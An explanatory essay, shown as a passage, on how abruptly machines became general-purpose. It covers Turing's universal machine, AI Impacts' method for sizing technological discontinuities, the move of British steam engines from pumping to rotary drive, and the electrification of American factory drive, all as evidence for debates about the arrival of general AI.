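# From special-purpose to general-purpose machines: how abrupt the historical transitions were, and what they show about AI

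## What makes a machine general-purpose, and how a jump is measured

A special-purpose machine does one task or a small fixed set of tasks, while a general-purpose machine can be used for many different tasks without being rebuilt. Several technologies began as special-purpose machines and became general-purpose ones. Steam engines at first only pumped water, early electronic calculators handled one kind of sum, and engineers used to design a new chip for each product. Artificial intelligence has a similar distinction between narrow AI, which is made for one task or domain, such as playing chess, and general AI, which handles many different tasks, including ones that nobody specifically built it for.

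People who forecast AI study older machines because they disagree about whether general AI will arrive in a jump or by degrees. If it arrives in a jump, the first general system may far exceed everything before it. If it arrives by degrees, weaker general systems appear first, and their faults give some warning about the stronger ones. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has done much of the historical work on this question. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) lists what a jump to artificial general intelligence (AGI) might bring: one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a single deployment that matters more than any other, or some other very sudden surprise. The first two would arguably require a large jump, so how much planning they deserve depends on how likely a jump is. A steady rise could give societies time to adapt,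 according to Discover Magazine's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, an article about AI Impacts' offer of $50 to $500 for strong historical examples of abrupt technological change.

### Range of tasks and switching cost

How general a machine is depends on the range of tasks it can do and on the time, money and skill it takes to switch it from one task to another.

Sewing machines show how both vary. A clothing factory may own a machine that sews only buttonholes. A household sewing machine makes buttonholes more slowly, but it also sews seams, hems and zips, and the user can switch between these jobs in a minute or so by changing a metal foot and turning a dial. A mechanic could perhaps convert the buttonhole machine to another stitch, but that would take new parts and a day in the workshop, which amounts to rebuilding it. The household machine is more general, but it is still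 a machine for joining cloth, and there is no natural point at which adding stitches stops a sewing machine from being special-purpose.

The number of tasks a machine can do also depends partly on how a task is defined. An embroidery machine that reads its patterns from a computer file can stitch any number of designs and switch between them in seconds. Its range is unlimited if each design counts as a task, but it does only one thing if all embroidery counts as one task.

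Computers are much more versatile than this. In *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing*, Nielsen (2015) imagines a car salesperson saying that a car can also turn into a bicycle, an aeroplane, a submarine and a spaceship. A customer would take this for a joke, yet people expect about as much of a computer, which can be a flight simulator, a set of accounts and a telephone on the same afternoon. Nielsen attributes this to computers being both programmable, so that new instructions change what they do, and universal. Programmability alone is not enough, since the embroidery machine is also programmable but cannot do accounts.

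### Turing's universal machine

A computer is universal if it can run any program, given enough memory and time. The idea comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing, who was working on a problem in logic. He wanted to know whether a mechanical method could decide, for any statement in a formal system, if the statement was provable in that system. To answer this, he first had to define a mechanical method precisely, which he did in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936).

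Turing's answer was an imaginary machine that works on a paper tape. The tape is divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and the machine looks at one square at a time. It has a finite number of internal states. A table of rules determines everything the machine does. For each combination of state and symbol, the table gives the symbol to write, whether to move one square left, one square right or not at all, and which state to enter next. Each table makes the machine do one job, such as printing 0 and 1 alternately forever, which is the first example in the paper.

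Turing's step towards generality was to write the table as a string of symbols. Take the rule "in state 1, on a blank square, print 0, move right and go to state 2". Turing wrote each state as D followed by as many As as its number, and each symbol as D followed by Cs, with a bare D for a blank and DC for 0. He wrote a move to the right as R. The rule becomes DADDCRDAA. Replacing each letter with a digit gives 313325311, and joining all the rules, with a separator between them, encodes the whole machine as one long number.

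The description of a machine is now data, the same sort of thing that these machines already read and write. Turing then designed one machine that finds such a description at the start of its tape and computes whatever the described machine would have computed. The entry on him in the philosophy encyclopedia, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, compares the description to a program and the universal machine to the computer that runs it. The companion entry, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, sets out the procedure. One part of the tape holds the description. Another part holds a running record of the imitated machine's situation: what is on its tape, which square it is looking at, and what state it is in. The universal machine then goes round a loop:

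- It looks up the latest situation in the record.
- It searches the description for the rule that fits that state and symbol.
- It writes out the next situation, with the changes that the rule orders, and goes back to the beginning.

A single fixed table of rules can do all of this by finding, comparing and copying symbols, without any understanding of what the imitated machine is for. The user changes the tape to get a different machine.

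Universality is a yes-or-no property of a design, unlike range and ease of switching between tasks, which vary by degree. A design is not universal if there is any program it could not run even with unlimited memory and time. A machine that can imitate one universal machine is also universal, because it can do everything that machine can do. Extra parts can make a universal machine faster or easier to use, but they don't expand what it can compute in principle. A universal machine doesn't need many parts, and mathematicians have been finding very small ones since the 1950s. Whether intelligence has a comparable threshold is a separate and disputed question.

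Even a machine that can run any program has limits. Turing used the universal machine to prove that there are problems no machine can solve. The belief that such machines can carry out every mechanical method rests on arguments that Turing found persuasive but, as Nielsen points out, mathematically unsatisfactory.

The more practical limits are memory and speed. Turing's definition assumes a tape that never runs out and places no bound on how long a calculation may take. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some calculations that are possible under that definition would need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. Turing acknowledged both limits in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), writing that, "considerations of speed apart", one digital computer could replace all the machines built for different computing processes, and that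 most actual computers have only a finite store. Turing put the storage of the machine then working at Manchester at about 165,000 binary digits, or roughly 20 kilobytes, which is too little for an ordinary digital photograph. A design can therefore be universal from the start, while the range of tasks people can actually do with it grows gradually as memory and speed improve.

Switching a universal machine to a new task still takes work. Turing noted that the computer must be programmed afresh for each new machine it is to mimic. Programming replaces building a new machine, but somebody still has to know how to do the task in enough detail to write the program.

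### General-purpose technologies

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg brought the similar term "general-purpose technology" into economics in 1995. It means a technology that is used across most of an economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. The term refers to a technology's effects much more than to what one machine can do. A printing press does a single job, yet cheap printed pages changed almost every trade that relied on writing. A universal computer confined to a laboratory has almost no effect on the economy, even though it is as general as a machine can be.

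In *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, the engineer Smith calls the term "general-purpose technology" jarring, arguing that affecting whole economies is a measure of a technology's success, not its generality. Some economists also leave these effects out of the definition. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey define general-purpose technologies by their technical characteristics, and include technologies with a single purpose as well as those with many. So on their definition too, a general-purpose technology need not be a general-purpose machine. Someone who calls AI a general-purpose technology is making a claim about industries and growth, not about whether any one AI system can do many things.

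### How to size a jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as a single advance that puts some measure of progress well above its earlier trend. The size of a discontinuity is how many years early the progress came. This allows a more exact comparison of a steam engine with a chip than words like "revolutionary" do.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how to calculate the size of a jump in years. The researcher picks a measure and finds at least two earlier records, the minimum needed to calculate a past rate of progress. The researcher then works out how many years the new advance would have taken at that rate and subtracts the years that actually passed since the last record.

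Suppose the best machine of some kind produced 20 units an hour in one year and 40 units ten years later, a rise of 2 units a year. The next year, a new device produces 70. The increase of 30 units equals 15 years of progress at the earlier rate. Since one year has passed, the discontinuity is 14 years.

That answer assumes that progress adds the same amount each year, but the trend may instead be exponential, with output multiplying by the same factor each year. On that assumption, the same two records show output doubling every ten years, or growing by about 7 per cent a year. At that pace, going from 40 to 70 takes 10 × log₂(70/40) years, or about 8. Subtracting the one year that passed puts the device about 7 years ahead of the trend, and AI Impacts reports a discontinuity only when a jump is at least ten years ahead. The device therefore counts as a discontinuity only if the earlier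 trend was linear, and two earlier records are too few to show whether it was.

Fitting an exponential trend to the same two starting records always gives the smaller jump, because the curve is already at its steepest when the new device arrives. AI Impacts favours exponential trends in doubtful cases, which makes its method somewhat less likely to find jumps. Using other curves can change the result even more. AI Impacts estimates that the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. It was 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which bends upwards even faster and also fits the earlier warships.

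A discontinuity of 10 to 100 years counts as moderate, and one of 100 years or more counts as large. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity robust if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it. Without that check, a noisy or sparse record would produce apparent jumps that should surprise nobody. Because the calculation subtracts the time elapsed, a measure that stands still for a century and then makes up the whole century's expected progress at once has a discontinuity of zero.

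A change in the rate of progress is different from a jump. The land speed record had been rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year, and around the arrival of jet-propelled cars the rate rose to 164 miles per hour a year. AI Impacts compared the records with a single linear trend and found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. It found four such jumps, the largest equal to 25 years, when it split the records into several linear trends.

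### Counts that start from zero

A jump cannot be usefully measured in years of earlier progress if there was no earlier progress. AI Impacts gives the example of the Xootr, a brand of scooter. On the first day of production, the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one. The earlier rate of progress was zero, so the jump equalled infinitely many years of progress. Every count that starts at zero has such a jump, however trivial the invention, so AI Impacts separates these cases from jumps in a measure that was already changing.

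The number of working universal machines went from zero to one, but that alone doesn't show how much better the first one was than the calculators people already had. Judging that requires a broader measure with a history, such as calculations per second or the cost of a calculation. AI Impacts argues that if a new ability really mattered, some broader measure would jump with it, though it acknowledges that it may not have looked properly at very broad measures. The argument is convincing for speed and cost, which have long records, but weaker for generality itself, because people have rarely kept a yearly record of how many different tasks one machine could do.

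### The five measures

A machine can change suddenly in one respect and slowly in another, so it helps to distinguish its design principle, its performance on a given task, its cost, the range of tasks people use it for, and its effect on the economy.

A machine's design principle often either has a property, such as universality, or lacks it. Historians can date such a change, but there is usually no trend to measure it against. AI Impacts' method works best for performance on a given task, although the result depends heavily on which measure of performance is used. By AI Impacts' figures, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of sending a short message across the ocean 2,085 years ahead of its trend. But when AI Impacts tracked the amount of information a line carries multiplied by the distance, for telecommunications as a whole from 1840 to 2015, it found no jump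 of ten years or more.

A technology's performance can jump while its cost-effectiveness barely changes. AI Impacts explains why with a hypothetical gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500 metres a second. Gunmakers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so bullet speed might jump while buyers got little more value for their money. Nuclear weapons may be a real example. They were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear gain in cost-effectiveness, though it admits the evidence is weak.

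A machine's range of tasks here means the tasks people actually use it for. A universal computer has its full range in principle from the start, but people can't use it for a particular task until its memory is large enough and someone has written the program.

The effect on the economy usually comes last because it depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology among its possible users. Diffusion can be slow even when copying is almost free. A company could put a better audio player on every computer in the world at little expense, but AI Impacts observes that people would still adopt it gradually because the player they already have is only slightly worse.

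## Steam engines: from pumping water to driving any machine, 1700 to 1870

For most of the eighteenth century, steam engines did little but pump water. In the early 1780s engineers found ways to make them turn a shaft steadily enough to drive mill machinery, and around 1800 a lighter type of engine made steam vehicles feasible. Historians have counted Britain's early engines in enough detail to compare how quickly their uses, fuel consumption, cost and economic effect changed.

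### Engines that could only pump

The first steam engine in industrial use, which Thomas Savery patented in 1698, was itself a pump. An attendant let steam from a boiler into an iron vessel and poured cold water over the outside. The steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed water up a pipe into the vessel. Fresh steam then forced that water up a second pipe. The engine had no piston, so it could not drive another machine. *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (Nuvolari, 2004) reports that it could draw water up 20 to 30 feet and force it up about as far again, which was too little for most mines.

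Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Dartmouth, separated the engine from the pump. The engine he completed in 1712 had an upright cylinder, open at the top, with a piston inside. A chain joined the piston to one end of a rocking beam, and the rods of the mine pump hung from the other end. The weight of the rods pulled the piston up while steam filled the cylinder below it. A jet of cold water then condensed the steam, and the atmosphere pressed the piston down, which raised the rods. Longer rods could reach a deeper pump, so the engine could drain mines far too deep for Savery's.

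Newcomen's engine was reliable, and local craftsmen could build most of it, but its motion was uneven. It did work only on the piston's downward stroke, and its chain could pull but not push. The piston started each downward stroke slowly and sped up as the resistance fell, then the pump rods pulled it back up faster. This mattered little for pumping, where only the amount of water raised is important, but spinning needs a steady speed. *The Steam Revolution*, an online history of the change to rotary engines, notes that any variation in speed makes the thread thicker in some places and thinner in others.

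The historian John Kanefsky's database of British steam engines built up to 1800 lists 22 from about 1750. All were Newcomen engines, and all pumped water. Twenty drained mines, one supplied a Cornish country house and one supplied a London waterworks.

### Pumping water onto a wheel

An engine that could only pump could still drive machinery if it pumped water onto a waterwheel. The water turned the wheel on its way down, and the engine lifted it back up to be used again. Nuvolari dates the first of these "water-returning" engines to 1742, probably at the Coalbrookdale ironworks. Ironmasters used them to keep their furnace bellows working when streams ran low in droughts.

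The wheel turned smoothly even when the engine pumped jerkily, but the owner paid for the energy lost in both machines. By Nuvolari's figures, the average Newcomen engine in 1769 converted only about 0.8 per cent of the heat in its coal into useful work. If the wheel captured two-thirds of that work, the machinery would have received little more than 0.5 per cent of the coal's energy.

Some engineers thought this was the best that steam could do. John Smeaton, who had improved the Newcomen engine more than anyone, doubted that the rocking beam of an engine "can ever produce a perfect circular motion". In Manchester, Joshua Wrigley sold Savery-type engines in which the waterwheel itself opened and closed the steam valves. They wasted coal but were cheap to install, and they needed a reservoir instead of a river. The mill that the cotton manufacturer Richard Arkwright built in central Manchester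 in 1782 also began with a pumping engine and a waterwheel. Steam was therefore driving bellows and mills indirectly some forty years before an engine could drive them directly.

### From a stroke to a turning shaft

James Watt, an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, worked out why the Newcomen engine burned so much coal. Its cylinder had to be hot to fill with steam and cold to condense it, so every stroke burned fuel to reheat the metal. In 1765 Watt thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, which could stay cold while the cylinder stayed hot. He patented this separate condenser in 1769, and the first full-size engines followed in 1776. The condenser made pumping affordable where coal was expensive, above all in the copper and tin mines of Cornwall, but it did not give the engine a new use.

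Mill owners already wanted engines that could turn machinery. In June 1775 Samuel Rowe of Macclesfield asked Watt's firm for a "steam-wheel" to drive a horse-driven silk mill, according to The Hopkin Thomas Project. Watt's business partner, Matthew Boulton, replied that they had a rotary engine but could not yet be very precise about it. The engine was a hollow wheel in which steam pushed mercury round, and Watt never got it to work well. By 1781 Boulton was pressing him to try again, writing that the mining market was nearly full and that people in the big towns were "Steam Mill Mad".

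Other inventors produced rotary motion first, using Newcomen engines. In 1779 Matthew Wasbrough built an engine that turned a shaft with a toothed wheel and a catch. He smoothed the motion with a flywheel, a heavy wheel that gains speed when the engine pushes hard and keeps the shaft turning when it does not. James Pickard replaced the toothed wheel with a crank and patented the arrangement in 1780. A crank is an arm fixed to the shaft, which a rod pushes round as a cyclist's leg pushes a pedal. People had known about cranks for centuries, but Pickard's combination let an engine drive a mill without a waterwheel, and manufacturers were soon building Newcomen engines of this kind in some numbers.

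Pickard's patent kept Watt from using the crank, so in 1781 Watt patented several substitutes. The best was the sun-and-planet gear, in which a cogwheel fixed to the end of the engine's rod travels round a second cogwheel on the shaft and turns it. *The Steam Revolution* credits the idea to William Murdoch, one of Watt's mechanics. The gear gave mill owners no advantage over a crank, but it let Boulton and Watt offer them an engine that burned much less coal than Newcomen's. After Pickard's patent expired in 1794, the firm generally switched to the crank.

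Watt's next patent, in 1782, was for the double-acting cylinder. Steam entered alternately above and below the piston, so the engine pushed in both directions. This roughly doubled the power of a cylinder of a given size and made the motion much more even. Because the piston now had to push the beam as well as pull it, Watt replaced the chain with a set of jointed rods that let the piston move in a straight line while the end of the beam moved in an arc. With these changes, an engine could drive cotton-spinning machinery directly and well.

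The load on a mill engine changes whenever somebody starts or stops a machine it drives. To hold the speed steady, Watt added a governor in 1788, a device that millers already used in windmills. Two weights swing on a spindle that the engine turns. If the engine speeds up, the weights fly outwards and partly close the steam valve, and if it slows down, they drop and open the valve.

Selling engines to mills also required a common measure of power, since a brewer and a cotton spinner could not both measure power in gallons of water pumped. Watt defined one horsepower as the power needed to lift 33,000 pounds by one foot every minute. Rules of thumb soon followed, such as one horsepower for every 100 cotton spindles, so a buyer in a new trade could work out what size of engine to order.

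Watt distrusted high-pressure steam, fearing that exploding boilers would turn people against steam engines. His patent expired in 1800, and at about that time Richard Trevithick, a Cornish engineer, built a simple engine that worked at about 25 pounds per square inch and released its used steam into the open air. It needed no condenser, air pump or beam, which made it small and cheap to install, although it burned about a quarter more coal than Watt's. Its smaller size and weight mattered most for transport. Trevithick built a steam locomotive in 1804. Lienhard, an engineer at the University of Houston, points out that mines had by then been moving coal and ore on tramways for decades. Light high-pressure engines also went into boats.

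### Counting the engines and their uses

Much of the numerical evidence comes from a survey that Kanefsky and J. Robey published in 1980. They recorded the date, type, county and industry of every engine they could find from 1700 to 1800. They traced 2,191 engines and thought the true total might be 2,400 to 2,500, far above the 1,330 of an earlier count. The survey counts engines built, so it doesn't show how long each one ran. It probably counts some engines twice because their owners moved them, and misses small ones that left no record.

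Kanefsky has continued to correct the list, and readers of the online version can send in omissions. A mapped edition from Campop, a Cambridge research group, has a field for what each engine did, with separate entries for pumping, for recirculating water over a wheel and for driving textile machinery. The revisions have also affected the estimate of total power. Bottomley (2024) reports in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70* that Kanefsky first estimated English steam power in 1800 at 35,000 to 40,000 horsepower, and that later work supports the upper end of that range.

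Boulton and Watt's order books show the change of use most clearly. Nuvolari counts 496 engines by 1800, 38 per cent for pumping and 62 per cent rotary. Saylor Academy's *Steam Power during the Industrial Revolution* divides the same total into 164 pumping engines, 24 for blast furnaces and 308 for mill machinery, so Nuvolari's 38 per cent evidently includes the blast-furnace engines. *The Steam Revolution* gives lower numbers, 171 pumping and 278 rotary, but the rotary share is again 62 per cent. The customers included flour mills, distilleries, rope works, and sugar and tobacco manufacturers. Cotton spinners in Lancashire were the largest group, with 44 engines.

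Boulton and Watt built only about a fifth of the engines in Kanefsky and Robey's survey. Their sales do not represent the rest, because Newcomen engines were used mainly for pumping, and buyers who wanted steady rotation had good reason to choose Watt's. But some mills also used Newcomen engines. In the 1790s Francis Thompson and the firm of Bateman and Sherratt built versions with two cylinders that pushed the beam alternately, and these ran fairly successfully in Lancashire.

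### How fast the engines spread

The number of users of a new technology often follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off as few possible users remain. The simplest formula for such a curve is the logistic:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−a(t − b)))

Here N(t) is the number of engines built by year t, K is the number at which growth will stop, b is the year when the total reaches half of K, and a sets how steep the curve is. A convenient measure of speed is the time taken to go from 10 to 90 per cent of K, which is about 4.4/a.

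When curves of this type are fitted to Kanefsky's data for each county, Newcomen engines take an average of 68 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent, and Watt engines take 18 years. In the logistic formula, a is then about 0.065 for Newcomen engines and 0.24 for Watt engines. A more flexible, asymmetrical version of the curve fitted Newcomen engines better in 11 of 21 counties, perhaps because competition from Watt engines slowed their later growth.

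Part of the difference between the two engines reflects how they were sold. Local millwrights put up most Newcomen engines, while Boulton and Watt marketed theirs nationally from the start. High coal prices also held back the Newcomen engine more than the Watt engine. Among otherwise similar counties, each extra shilling on the price of coal was associated with 0.7 fewer Newcomen engines between 1775 and 1800, but had no clear effect on the number of Watt engines.

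The figure of 18 years is somewhat uncertain because the data on Watt engines cover only 25 years, and a curve fitted to so short a record can easily make a pause look like the end of growth. The levelling-off also wasn't a limit on steam power as a whole, which was still at an early stage in 1800.

### Coal, cost and competition from water

Engineers of the time measured fuel economy as "duty", the number of pounds of water an engine could raise one foot on a bushel of coal. Nuvolari gives an average duty of 5.6 million for Newcomen engines in 1769, and 9.45 million for the improved one Smeaton built in 1772. Watt's pumping engines at first reached 18 million and later 26 million. This means the coal needed to produce one horsepower for an hour fell from about 30 pounds to 18, then 9, then 6.5.

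Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, gives a higher figure for the Watt engine, 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. Nuvolari's figures may be lower because they describe pumping engines of a mature design. Crafts puts high-pressure engines in the mid-nineteenth century at 5 pounds and the best engines of the early twentieth century at 2.

Steam was slow to become the main source of power despite cheaper fuel. The horsepower figures below are from Kanefsky, and the costs, which are not adjusted for inflation, are from Crafts.

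| Year | Steam (horsepower) | Water (horsepower) | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.5 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.4 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.0 |

The costs are for a textile mill in an area with cheap coal, except those for 1760, which are for a mine pump. In 1800, after two decades of rotary engines, waterwheels still supplied more than three times as much power as steam, and windmills supplied another 15,000 horsepower. Steam power doubled about every 14 years between 1760 and 1800 and at almost the same pace between 1800 and 1830. After that it doubled about every 11 years, although some of the later increase comes from a change in how people measured horsepower.

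The cost of steam power did not fall between 1800 and 1830. Because most other prices were falling, it rose in real terms in the textile districts. High-pressure engines that reused their steam were saving coal in Cornish mines by the 1810s, but Crafts finds that they did not pay in textile mills until the stronger Lancashire boiler appeared in the early 1840s. *Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models in Relation to Water Power* concludes that water remained the cheapest source of power throughout the nineteenth century. But the difference was trivial by the 1840s, and a mill that needed to expand could not always find another stretch of river.

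### The effect on the economy

Crafts estimated steam's effect on the British economy using growth accounting, which divides the growth of output per worker among its sources. An improving machine contributes to this growth because workers have more of it to work with and because each unit of what it supplies becomes cheaper.

For example, Crafts calculated the contribution of mill and mine engines between 1870 and 1910 by adding two parts. Steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year, and steam engines earned 2.2 per cent of national income. Multiplying the two gives about 0.09 percentage points a year. Over the same period, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. Across the 9.66 million horsepower in use in 1910, that saved £37.7 million, or 1.84 per cent of GDP. Spread over 40 years, the saving adds about 0.05 percentage points a year, for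 a total of 0.14.

Crafts made the same estimate for earlier periods and added railways, which depended on steam. The results are in percentage points of growth in output per worker each year:

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

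*Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004) concludes that steam contributed little to growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a hundred years after Watt's invention. Railways accounted for about two-thirds of that peak effect. The contribution of stationary engines, which ran mills and mines, was still rising after 1870. Computers and communications equipment added 0.68 percentage points to annual American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam added to Britain's in any of the periods studied.

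Growth accounting doesn't show how Britain would have fared without steam. It also omits benefits to other firms, such as those manufacturers gained because steam let them cluster in cities. Crafts thinks these benefits were negligible before 1850 and larger afterwards. If so, counting them would make the late peak more pronounced.

Bottomley disputes both the data and the reasoning behind such modest estimates. Figures for steam power in the nineteenth century rest largely on government factory returns, so Bottomley checked the 1870 return for one county, Suffolk, against newspapers, engine makers' registers and trade directories. The return listed 1,792 horsepower in use, while the other records pointed to at least 5,186. Bottomley then applied the shortfall in Suffolk's manufacturing to the whole country and adjusted other sectors separately, which raised the estimate for the United Kingdom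 in 1870 by 60 per cent, to about 3.3 million horsepower. This national estimate relies heavily on evidence from one farming county, though Bottomley chose cautious assumptions throughout.

Bottomley also argues that water often could not have replaced steam at any price. In 1858 the market town of Bury St Edmunds asked whether river power could pump its water supply and was told that the river did not fall far enough, though the steam engine it then bought produced only about 8 horsepower. London's four sewage pumping stations together produced 2,528 horsepower, while an above-average waterwheel produced 40. This is a strong objection to estimates that compare the cost of steam with the cost of water power, but a weaker one to Crafts, who calculates savings by comparing each generation of steam engine with the one before.

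The new figures change the estimated size of the effect more than its timing. As a rough adjustment, raising Crafts's estimate for stationary engines in 1850–1870 by 60 per cent gives about 0.19 points a year, which is still small. Suffolk had only 16 recorded engines in 1837, but its steam power then doubled every six or seven years. This growth came before high-pressure engines were common in industry, which casts doubt on Crafts's view that the technology had to wait for them. Bottomley points to cheaper coal, as coastal shipping improved and Ipswich opened a large dock in 1842. Industrial counties with cheap coal may have taken up steam earlier.

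### Whether the early 1780s were a jump

The five measures changed at different times. The design principle changed in several steps between 1765 and about 1800, and two of the parts that made rotary motion possible, the crank and the governor, were old devices newly applied to steam engines. Performance at pumping improved most sharply just before the rotary engine appeared. The duty of Smeaton's 1772 engine was about 70 per cent higher than that of the average engine in 1769, and Watt's first engines then nearly doubled Smeaton's figure. Because the 1769 figure is an average and the 1772 figure is for the best engine, they can't reliably show how many years of earlier progress Watt's advance was equal to. Cost fell in stages, with a thirty-year pause after 1800, and the economic effect came last.

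The range of tasks steam engines performed is the strongest candidate for a jump. For about seventy years, the engines did little but move water. Then, roughly three years after Pickard's patent, a Watt engine could drive a mill, and by 1800 most of Boulton and Watt's engines were doing something other than pumping. The change was so quick because millwrights had long built corn mills, hammers and spinning machines to run off the turning shaft of a waterwheel. Once an engine could turn a shaft steadily, it could take over most of those jobs without the machines being redesigned.

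The jump may have been less abrupt than it looks, for two reasons. Water-returning engines had been doing some of this work since the 1740s, so part of the jump was the removal of a wasteful intermediate step. Steam also spread far more slowly across industries than across Boulton and Watt's orders. Crafts notes that mining and cotton still used almost half of all steam power in 1870, though that share would be lower on Bottomley's figures. Kanefsky's database gives a date and a purpose for most engines, so it could be used to count the different uses in each year up to 1800, which would be a better test than one firm's sales.

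Even if the range of tasks steam engines could do jumped in the early 1780s, this had little effect on the economy at first because waterwheels already did most of the tasks that the engines took on, usually more cheaply. By 1800, Boulton and Watt's engines could produce about 11,200 horsepower in total, according to Saylor Academy, less than a tenth of what Britain got from its waterwheels.

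## Electric motors: from one per factory to one per machine, 1880 to 1930

Unlike steam engines, electric motors turned shafts from the beginning, and by the 1880s most factory machines already ran off a turning shaft. A motor could drive almost any of them, but engineers had laid out the factories to suit steam engines and waterwheels. American manufacturers took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power, largely because they also had to change their factories.

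### Why a motor could drive almost anything

In a simple electric motor, current flows through coils of wire that sit between magnets. The magnetic force pushes the coils round, and they turn a shaft. A belt or gear can connect that shaft to a loom, a lathe or a printing press. The motor gets its power through a wire, so it doesn't need a boiler or coal store beside it.

The efficiency of electric motors also varied little with size, unlike that of steam engines. The energy researcher Warren Devine reports in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* that a steam engine of 5 to 10 horsepower burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while one of 500 to 1,000 horsepower could run on 1.5 pounds. A factory owner who used steam therefore had good reason to buy one big engine and share it among all the machines, a reason that disappeared with electric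 motors.

Early motors were too weak for most factory work. Few exceeded one horsepower until 1885, when Frank Sprague introduced reliable models of up to 15 horsepower. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reports that 250 of Sprague's motors were running in American cities by the end of 1886. Printers and makers of clothing and textiles were among the first buyers, because they needed clean, steady power.

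Small workshops had the most to gain. In 1891 the engineer Louis Bell put the usual charge for electric power at $6 per horsepower per month. At that price, five horsepower cost about as much per day as the wages of the man needed to tend a small steam engine. Large factories already had efficient engines. ETHW's *How They Won the Market*, a history of the competition between motors and steam engines, explains that electricity could hardly compete on energy costs where steam was established, so it had to offer something that steam could not easily provide.

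### One motor turning the old shafts

In a steam-powered factory, the engine turned line shafts, metal rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the line shafts to shorter countershafts, and more belts ran from the countershafts down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order in which the work was done. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even if only one machine was in use. A broken line shaft could stop every machine in a room.

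The simplest way to electrify such a factory was to replace the engine with a large motor and change nothing else. Engineers call this electric line-shaft drive. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms and another drove 500, both through the existing pulleys. According to a 1950 article in Westinghouse Engineer, the main question at the start of the twentieth century was whether the motor was big enough, and buyers usually settled it by choosing one that was clearly larger than necessary.

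This arrangement mainly saved on the cost of getting power to the building. The Taftville mill could use a dam some distance upriver, and a printer in Boston could replace an engine with a motor that took up less than a tenth of the space. Inside the factory, turning the shafting still wasted power. Contemporary estimates of this loss ranged from about a third to three-quarters of what the engine supplied. Line-shaft drive also didn't reduce building costs or downtime, or improve the layout, but it was cheap to install, and one shoe factory in Maine kept it until 1962.

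### One motor for each group of machines

In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding urged manufacturers to use electricity to distribute power within the factory as well as to bring it there. They could divide their machines into groups and give each group a short line shaft with its own motor. This became known as group drive. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, was probably the first to use it on a large scale, with 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting in some 40 workshops.

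Group drive saved energy because workers could switch off the shafts in one department while another was running. It typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of producing most goods, so even a 25 per cent saving lowered total costs by less than 1 per cent.

The other benefits mattered at least as much. A breakdown stopped one group of machines instead of the whole factory. Builders no longer had to cut holes for belts in floors and walls. Fires had spread through these holes, so many owners now paid lower insurance premiums. Shafts in different departments could point in different directions. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to power by belts from a single engine.

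### One motor for each machine

Unit drive gave each machine its own motor and did away with the shafts. In the 1890s most engineers advised it only for the largest machines, because it required far more motor capacity. Suppose ten machines each need 5 horsepower when working hardest but average only 1. A shared 10-horsepower motor might drive all ten, since they rarely all work hard at once. Unit drive would need ten 5-horsepower motors, or 50 horsepower in total. Devine reports that unit drive often took five to seven times the capacity of group drive.

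In return, a factory with unit drive lost no power to shafting, which sometimes nearly doubled the overall efficiency of its power supply at full load. Its roof could also be lighter because it no longer had to carry heavy shafts and pulleys. These savings sometimes covered the cost of the extra motors and wiring, but unit drive usually cost somewhat more to install than group drive.

The largest gains came from layout, because manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work and move materials shorter distances. With the belts gone, overhead cranes could reach any part of the floor, and workers could carry portable electric tools to a large workpiece. If a motor failed, only one machine stopped. The United States Government Printing Office fitted in 40 more presses without enlarging its building.

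In 1901 Francis Crocker, an electrical engineer at Columbia University, reviewed manufacturers' reports and found that output often rose by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These were favourable reports from early adopters, so they probably overstate the typical gain. Still, driving machinery accounted for less than a tenth of total production costs, so even a fraction of that gain was worth more than eliminating the cost of power. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

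### How quickly factories changed over

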